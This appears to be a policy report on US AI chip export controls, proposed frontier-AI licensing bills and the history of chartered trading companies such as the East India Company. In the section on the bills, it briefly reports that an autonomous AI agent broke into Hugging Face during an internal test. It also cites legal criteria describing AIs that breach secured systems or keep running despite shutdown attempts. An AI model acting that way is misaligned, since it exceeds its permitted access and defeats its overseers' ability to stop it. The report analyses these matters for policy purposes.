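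National status was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group. It covered one country at a time, with a cap on each company rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Companies in both classes had to report to BIS, accept limits on whom they served, and meet security standards modelled on those for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data.

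Approval would have let a company hold far more compute. A typical country's quota was about 50,000 H100s over three years, which all its unapproved buyers had to share. A single company with national status could eventually have had more than six times that many. An American cloud company with universal status could have built data centers in the same country without using any of the quota. A Swiss company could not have gained universal status, however good its security was, because of where it was headquartered.

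BIS ranked companies this way because it believed that some risk of theft or diversion remained even with an approved company in an allied country that had strong export controls. It therefore wanted the largest clusters of chips in the places where the risk was lowest. It also required allied buyers to certify that they would not, without permission, rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models.

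None of this was tested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and allied governments. BIS formally rescinded the rule and the data-centre VEU programme in November 2026. It kept the older VEU programme and its claim to authority over chips made with US technology anywhere in the world.

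### The Gulf agreements

Meanwhile, the administration negotiated with individual governments and companies. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the state, would build it, and American companies would operate much of its compute. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to run the first large part, called Stargate UAE. During the same trip, Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced large purchases from Nvidia and AMD.

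The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's, to prevent the diversion of US technology, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but did not publish them in full. Even at 40,000 TPP per chip, each authorisation came to 1.4 billion TPP, well above the Diffusion Rule's three-year quota for a typical country.

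Having American companies operate the machines deals with part of the risk. An American operator decides who can log in, and US authorities can prosecute it if it lets in the wrong customer. The host government still controls the land, the electricity and the police, so the arrangement also depends on that government's goodwill. There were no criteria by which a third country could qualify for the same deal, so it would have had to negotiate its own.

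BIS later put the Emirati arrangement into its general rules. Since July 2026, most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE have needed a licence, which officials will normally grant, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). No licence is needed if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved entities. So BIS still designates foreign chip holders by name, but only for a country that negotiated this arrangement.

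### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In October 2023 BIS barred suppliers from sending advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly forbid renting computing time to such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips themselves.

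On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule to stop this. Interim final rules take effect before public comment, in this case on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for an agency's own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just publicly blamed Commerce for poor oversight of chip exports, according to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

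Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and a company counts as coming from one if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking who will use the data centre.

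BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites, neither site exceeds the threshold alone. Together they provide about 12.7 million TPP, which puts the operator over the threshold if the sites are linked.

The duty continues after delivery. An operator that starts out serving local hospitals and later rents a large cluster to a Chinese company needs permission for the change, even if it bought the chips second-hand. It cannot avoid the rule by training a model itself and giving the company the result, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as shops and social media companies do. Katten advises companies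 to check before relying on the exemption, because BIS's introduction to the rule suggests they will need a licence after 90 days anyway.

BIS expects suppliers to find out whom a foreign data centre serves by obtaining its records of its own customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that it knew of a forbidden use. An earlier BIS rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, also relied on customer checks when it allowed some sales to China. It required the recipient to screen remote users and capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

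Data centres that were already renting more than the threshold to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily repossess chips in Malaysia, but it can stop an operator from buying the next generation. That threat may be enough, because the hardware goes out of date in a few years.

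BIS also requires a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It will judge applications case by case and consider how well each country controls exports and cooperates with US enforcement. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the exporter files a monthly report. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review (2026).

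### Nationality as a stand-in for trust

In those five countries, an American company can receive 50,000 chips without submitting a security plan, while a local competitor needs a licence for even a single server. BIS is using nationality as a stand-in for trust, which makes some sense because US authorities can subpoena an American parent company, fine it and prosecute its executives. They have much less power over a company whose owners and assets are all in Singapore, which has said it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

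But BIS cannot tell from the location of a company's headquarters how well it guards its machines or who its customers are. Exporters file the monthly reports, which describe shipments. These reports are more frequent than the half-yearly ones under the 2024 programme, but they need not include an operator's full customer list or explain how it uses its computing power. American operators are still subject to the limit on renting to restricted companies. The exemption lets them receive chips without prior approval, and BIS then has to rely on suppliers' questions and its own investigations to find out what happens to the chips afterwards.

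Choosing firms by nationality can also exclude those from friendly countries. In the same rule, BIS restricted advanced chips from designers that it has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised because of where they are based, and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

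The best-known test of the headquarters approach is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had begun investigating it in 2024 after spotting signs that someone might be diverting chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited Megaspeed's premises with Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over what is now a criminal investigation. It has disclosed no charges, and Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* stresses that nobody has established any wrongdoing. Megaspeed told NPR and other outlets that its business was lawful and that it had hired outside lawyers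 to investigate internally.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when a chip company's chief executive resigned after acknowledging an extramarital affair. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected the woman of working for China, but NPR had not verified those reports and Beijing denies them. The affair helps to explain the timing of the new rule, since the administration had previously resisted further controls of this kind, but it is not evidence about where any chips went.

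Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Megaspeed is wholly owned by Swiftdata, a firm registered in Singapore. Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, relays a New York Times finding that it grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. If the New York Times is right, a check of only the registered owner would have missed Megaspeed's most important connection, which was to a Chinese company.

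Megaspeed's growth was another warning sign. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. An official reviewing an application under the 2024 programme would have asked which customers were behind that growth, and could have insisted on inspecting the site before the chips arrived. The actual inspection took place in June 2025, after most of the growth. Commerce says it became suspicious through monitoring chip sales for signs of diversion, which it could do for a company of any nationality.

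The five-country rule would have made a difference, because Megaspeed would now need a licence for new chips in Singapore or Malaysia, and officials could examine the company first. The case is therefore a fair argument for licensing foreign buyers in those countries. It is a much weaker argument for exempting American buyers, because a buyer with something to hide could set up a parent company in the United States as easily as in Singapore. Whether that would work depends on how closely BIS checks companies that claim to be headquartered in the United States.

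BIS also relies on suppliers to question their customers, but a supplier has little commercial reason to press a large customer about its tenants. According to LB.ua, Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records. The new presumption of knowledge helps because a supplier that doesn't ask risks penalties.

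### Objections to the rule

Law firms that advise chip suppliers and data centres have raised several objections, beginning with BIS's legal authority. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service, which BIS had earlier advised was outside the export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. BIS replies that the control is a "logical extension" of its existing controls. It can point out that the licence applies to the chips, which remain under US rules after export. That argument is fairly strong when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre it knows will serve China. It is weaker when a Malaysian company signs a new customer for machines it has owned for years, because no hardware moves and no American need be involved.

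Companies are probably more worried about past projects. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered renting where a restricted company buys the data centre's capacity or is its exclusive or main remote user (more than half of the use). It encourages companies that may have broken that rule to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects "contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the idea that the ban had been there all along without anyone noticing. BIS had reminded exporters of the 2023 rule in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), but that guidance concerned sending chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. An operator with many customers could reasonably have relied on the older advice about computing services. An operator that built a data centre for a single Chinese tenant has a weaker case, because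 it is hard to argue that the chips were for anyone else.

Another complaint is that the threshold of 750 H100s is too low, because a large cloud company could pass it without any one customer doing much that would worry a government. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. Raising the threshold would spare them that expense, but it would also let a Chinese developer rent more from each of several unconnected operators, none of which could see the total.

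According to Legal 500, BIS has not explained how it will decide applications from data centres, or what happens to an operator that applies but has no licence by the February deadline. In 2024, BIS told applicants what to submit and what officials would consider. Now a Malaysian operator with excellent security has no published standard it can use to prove that its security is good enough, which a nearby American competitor does not have to prove.

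## Proposals to license AI developers by law

In 2026 US officials held back AI models with an export-control letter and informal requests, and no law specified what a developer had to show before a release. Members of Congress have proposed such a law several times since 2023. By December 2026 one senator had introduced a bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Most of the other proposals require tests, audits and reports, and let an official intervene only after a danger appears.

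### Origins

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. In July *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, argued for safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and enforcement, which could include requiring a licence to deploy the most capable models or even to develop them. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, proposed an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models.

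Congress did not act on any of these proposals. In 2025 the same two senators proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. OpenAI also changed its position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the company openly advocated licensing in 2023. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from June 2026, calls for the government to test models but not to approve or block them.

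### Whom the law would cover

A licensing law needs a test that decides which developers it covers. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, uses the amount of computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds a spending test. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, sorts developers into three tiers. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), uses training cost and sales.

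| Proposal | Whom or what it covers |
|---|---|
| ControlAI | Developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP; data centres running above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| ARI | Developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
| FRONTIER Act, basic tier | Developers that have begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
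| FRONTIER Act, large tier | The same, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year |

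The data-centre threshold in the first row is very low. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, so roughly 100 of them would reach it, compared with about 750 for the Commerce Department's limit on renting to Chinese companies. A data centre exactly at the threshold would need 10⁸ seconds, more than three years at full speed, to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The low threshold makes it hard to escape the law by spreading a run over several small sites, but it would also require the regulator to license many operators who could never train a leading model alone.

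In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training computation is a poor trigger for regulation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That month OpenAI introduced o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to computing for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

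They also point out that the operations are hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved point, and a statute would have to specify whether those operations count. The question is harder when a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design and then trains a second model below the threshold. Developers would have reason to choose whichever counting method kept them under the limit.

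Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. The rules could then cover everything the company does, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the rules should be, so their scheme could work with or without a licence.

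Thresholds based on company size also leave gaps, particularly when they measure revenue. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion but earned only $1 billion would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so it would not have to hire an outside body for continuous assessment. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft that preceded the bill counted only companies with revenue above $50 million as frontier developers, which would have entirely exempted a laboratory with nothing yet to sell.

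The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce official in charge raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, although training an equally capable model takes less and less compute. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put the improvement in algorithms at around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below even ControlAI's limit. Allowing only increases protects small companies from outdated thresholds, but it lets equally capable models fall outside the law.

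Measuring capability directly would avoid these proxies, and ARI wants the regulator to adopt such a definition eventually. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence by capability. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running despite attempts to shut it down. If meeting one criterion were enough, current models might already qualify, since OpenAI reports early signs of AI accelerating its own development. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a dangerous ability may first emerge during training, before anyone has measured it.

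### Applying for a licence and keeping it

ControlAI proposes three licences. To get a training licence, a developer would have to submit detailed plans for managing the model's risks, including how to shut it down. Data-centre operators would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need a third licence and would have to declare the product's purpose and sector. The regulator would automatically approve products much like ones it had already licensed, unless they were significantly more capable. Without automatic approval, it would have to examine thousands of chatbots and office tools one by one.

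The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department licence for the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that assess the largest developers. In a detailed application, an IVO would have to describe its tests, explain how it would get developers to correct faults and how its methods would keep up with the technology, and prove its staff's qualifications. It would lose the licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose it if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it could show that it had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. Developers themselves would only have to register. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says they would have to disclose their ultimate owners. Ownership was also the question that caused trouble with Megaspeed.

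Under the FRONTIER Act, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A sufficiently useful model could therefore pass despite a fairly high chance of disaster, and the developer would supply most of the evidence of its usefulness. ARI proposes that the regulator set minimum standards in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and systems acting outside human control. The regulator could revise the technical requirements but could not reduce the margin of safety.

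Government examiners would enforce those standards, in an arrangement modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. They would check whether a developer followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. If a competent market of private verifiers developed, ARI would let them do some of the checking that developers followed their plans, but never let them judge whether a plan was good enough.

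Renewing a licence is awkward because AI models change. Ball notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, so a licence for one exact version would be out of date within days. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights or letting customers retrain the model. OpenAI similarly wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. ControlAI's proposed licences have no expiry date. Under ARI's blueprint, the entire law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

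The FRONTIER Act would fine companies up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A company that neglected one duty for a year would owe up to $365 million. That is about a ninth of the $3.3 billion a year a company must spend on AI to reach the top tier, so one in a close race might choose to pay rather than comply. Wilfully defying an emergency order would also be a crime, which would deter executives more than a fine they could treat as a business expense.

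### Who could refuse permission

Under ControlAI's scheme, a regulator could refuse permission to train a model, run a large data centre or build a product on a licensed model. The regulator would be an independent agency led by commissioners from both parties, and a separate board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The scheme also bans AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI, so no developer could get a licence for either, though the leading developers are openly pursuing both.

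OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, compulsory for the most capable models, but only once the centre had the staff and skill to do it. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. ARI notes that Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints for federal legislation.

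Ball's scheme would be voluntary for developers. Government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed, when customers misused its models. A developer that a certifier turned away could still sell its model but would face ordinary tort liability.

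Ball's bargain depends on developers fearing lawsuits. If courts rarely hold them responsible for what customers do, the protection is worth little and few will pay for certification. Liability also deters poorly when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns, and Ball designed the scheme mainly for the gravest harms. Still, the scheme has a real advantage over a single regulator because it would let governments compare several methods of oversight before anyone knows which works. ARI rejects the bargain and says passing an examination should never give a developer immunity.

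ARI does not require permission before a release, but it is closer to such a requirement than it first appears. If examiners and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer must halt until they settle the matter. Senior officials could also issue an emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order, then a 90-day final order that could be renewed on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

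Had ARI's rules been in force when Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models on the evening of Friday 12 June, government lawyers would have had to go to court by Monday evening. The FRONTIER Act would have let him keep the restrictions for longer than the 18 days they lasted. But he would have had to state his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and to find an imminent risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The jailbreak Anthropic described seems to fall well short of that threshold.

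The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military use, so a successor could argue that export controls were still available.

### The bills in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over in January, when bills that have not passed will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need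 about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The year's main legislative effort began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Under the draft, if a licensed verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. A judge, rather than a regulator, would therefore have had the power to block a release. The provision that drew the most opposition barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

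The sponsors then split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since been revising it so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to her version by early December.

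Two stronger texts appeared that month. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September he had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill goes further and requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime. The bill would in effect put the administration's present practice into law. Private verifiers would test the models.

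Hashim and colleagues nevertheless rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. It is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a House Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gained in capability and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let them forbid fully automated AI research. Emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of the law would take effect after 18 months.

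Crowell & Moring lists another SAFE AI Act, from Senator Mark Warner. It would have NIST, the federal standards institute, lead the testing and verification of models, and would ban software made to bypass their safety controls.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

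Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As drafted, the bill might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that it applies to systems offered to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing, and the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model. A bill limited to incidents in products on sale would not cover the period before release, when a developer knows least about its model.

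### Protection for incumbents

Critics of licensing say it protects the companies that already have licences. A large developer can staff a compliance department and sell its older models while it waits for approval, but a newcomer may have only one model and run out of investors' money before it is approved. Large developers also influence the standards, because a regulator will look at their existing practices.

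The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer that small firms are exempt. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues in a press release that tying the law to heavy investment in research leaves "smaller innovators" free to build. This is a convincing answer about cost, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Delay is more of a problem under a true licence, because a challenger would need the regulator's approval just when it had a model good enough to compete with the leaders.

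A deadline for decisions would help, as would enough staff. ControlAI hopes that fees from licensees will pay for the staff, as fees from drug makers do at the Food and Drug Administration.

OpenAI's change of mind is some evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that a licence mainly benefits established firms. If it did, one of the biggest might be expected to keep asking for it, though a company can dislike having to seek permission and still benefit when its rivals have to. A published licensing standard would also have been fairer to small developers than the secret framework of 2026.

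### Whether a regulator can judge the models

Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and notes that even researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. The Washington Examiner piece uses this lack of understanding to defend private verifiers. It argues that no one can yet say how much testing makes a model safe, so the science has to develop quickly, and that much of the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

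Private verifiers may well develop better tests than a government office would. But before licensing a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to find every element of the verifier's plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. An official who cannot tell whether a model is safe will have much the same difficulty judging a verifier's safety test.

ARI thinks the government can acquire the expertise if it has dedicated funding and freedom to hire, and expects the volume of work to be the greater problem. Banking supervisors examine firms that pay far better than they do. But CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is tiny compared with the budgets of the companies it tests, and Congress would have to increase it many times over before the examiners ARI proposes could do their job.

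Regulators will be unsure about many models, so a law's most important provision may be the one that determines what happens in those cases. A licence requires the developer to prove its case, so uncertainty delays the release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power puts the burden of proof on the Secretary instead, which allows a release to go ahead when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's deadline has the same effect, and a developer would also benefit from it if the testing centre were short of staff. The case for a licence is therefore much stronger for models whose failures would be irreversible than for those whose faults a company could correct after release.

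### Open-weight models

A licence binds only the developers a government can reach, so it does little about an open-weight model that a foreign company has published for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, on average. If the gap is still that short, a government that restricts a model to a few trusted firms gives them a lead of about three months. Anthropic's tests in June also suggested that the lead would be short, since the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the vulnerabilities that had caused problems for Fable 5.

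An average lag on general tests does not measure how long a particular dangerous ability will take to spread, and three months can be valuable. Anthropic's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Ball gives another reason to focus on the leading models. They let the state see in advance what many more people, some of them malicious, will soon have. He expected any capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. Neither benefit requires giving the licensed firms a permanent monopoly.

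The head start is much less useful when there is nothing to patch. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, holding it back for three months would only delay the danger unless governments used the time to prepare vaccines or to persuade other countries to restrict their own developers. Ball acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models with very little computing power. In 2025 he thought the benefits of such models probably outweighed the added risk, but said this could change.

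Domestic law could at least cover American releases. The FRONTIER Act counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so a developer would have to assess the catastrophic risk again before publishing them. The bill excludes dangerous information from its definition of catastrophic risk if the public can get it from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore could not rely on that exclusion merely by pointing to a Chinese model that gave the same answers. The developer might still argue that the help its model gave was already "publicly available", a phrase the bill uses elsewhere in the definition without ruling out similar AI models.

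## What trading companies and banks did with their charters

From about 1600, European rulers granted some trading companies charters with powers well beyond a monopoly, often including the power to raise troops, make treaties and punish offenders. In return, the companies put up the money, took the risk and advanced the state's interests in places state officials could not easily reach. Some companies kept their charters for generations, so historians can trace what happened when a government later wanted back some of the powers it had granted.

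### What each side got

*Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) argues that "company-states", rather than states, drove European expansion. These were trading firms run for profit whose charters gave them the power to wage war, make peace and govern. The arrangement suited rulers who wanted distant trade and territory but did not want to pay for them.

Merchants wanted exclusive rights because trade with Asia needed forts, soldiers and agreements with local rulers, and competitors could benefit from these without helping to pay for them. The English East India Company made this argument in 1683, when it sued Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader. The Company won, but the court held that the right to the trade came from the king (Srivastava, 2022, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*). Adam Smith, a fierce critic of the Company, partly accepted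 the argument. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he allowed that merchants who opened a risky new trade at their own expense might deserve a temporary monopoly, much as an inventor deserves a patent. He objected to permanent monopolies because customers had to pay for the company's waste as well as its profits.

The state also wanted cash. In 1698 Parliament gave the Asian trade to a new company whose backers had lent the government £2 million at 8% interest. Parliament had leverage because it had two bidders. The old Company had to merge with its rival, and they completed the merger in 1709. The government kept borrowing from the merged Company and owed it £4.2 million by 1793, according to Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*.

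The East India Company gained its powers gradually. Its 1600 charter let it make laws and punish offenders. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money. Stern (2011) argues in *The Company-State* that it acted as a government well before its mid-eighteenth-century conquests. In 1689 its directors wrote to Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India". Government ministers had no general right to read such letters until 1773.

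### The taxes of Bengal

Company troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Robins reports that annual collections rose from £606,000 just before the takeover to £2.5 million two years later. Because the emperor had made the grant, lawyers could dispute whether the British Crown had any claim to the money.

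Parliament opened an inquiry, and in 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. Ministers put off the question of who ruled Bengal, partly because the Crown did not want to govern it. They had secured a share of the revenue without learning much about how the Company raised it, and the Treasury now had its own reason to want collections to stay high.

The directors in London had similar trouble with their own staff. Clive and his colleagues set up a private monopoly over salt and other goods. The directors forbade it in 1766, but the men in Calcutta kept it going until September 1768. Company employees sent more than £1 million home in 1770–71.

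Bengal suffered a famine at the same time. The rains failed from August 1769, but the Company kept collecting taxes and even raised the rate. Some of its officials bought up grain and sold it at famine prices. Warren Hastings, who soon became governor, estimated that ten million people had died. Robins also cites the historian Rajat Datta's recent estimate of 1.2 million. News of the famine first reached London in December 1770, and in March 1771 the shareholders voted to raise their dividend to 12.5%.

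### The credit crisis and the loan of 1773

By then the Company was spending £3.2 million a year in Bengal on its army and trade, one and a half times its revenue. In June 1772 a London banker, Alexander Fordyce, disappeared, leaving debts of £550,000. About thirty banks failed in the next three weeks, and credit became scarce. The Company had more than £1.5 million in bills to pay, an overdue loan of £300,000 from the Bank of England and nearly £1 million in unpaid taxes. In August the directors secretly told the government that they needed at least £1 million. Shareholders learned of the trouble only when the news leaked in September.

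The Company now needed the state's money, and Parliament used that need to impose controls. One committee was already investigating the conduct of the Company's officials, and the prime minister, Lord North, set up another to examine its affairs in secret. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and limited its dividends to 6% until it repaid the loan. Parliament also passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general with a council of four, set up a supreme court in Calcutta and forbade officials to accept presents. Ministers gained the right to see all the correspondence the Company received from India. Until then they had relied on what the directors chose to tell them and on the accounts of former employees, some of whom had grudges.

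UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* describes the deal as a loan in exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority over the Indian territories. Robins interprets it more cautiously because North avoided the question of who owned Bengal. Parliament did not explicitly assert the Crown's sovereignty until 1813.

The rescue loan gave the government a stake in finding the Company customers. The Company had 18 million pounds of unsold tea in its London warehouses, so Parliament let it ship tea directly to America with a tax break. Colonists in Boston threw 90,000 pounds of it into the harbour that December.

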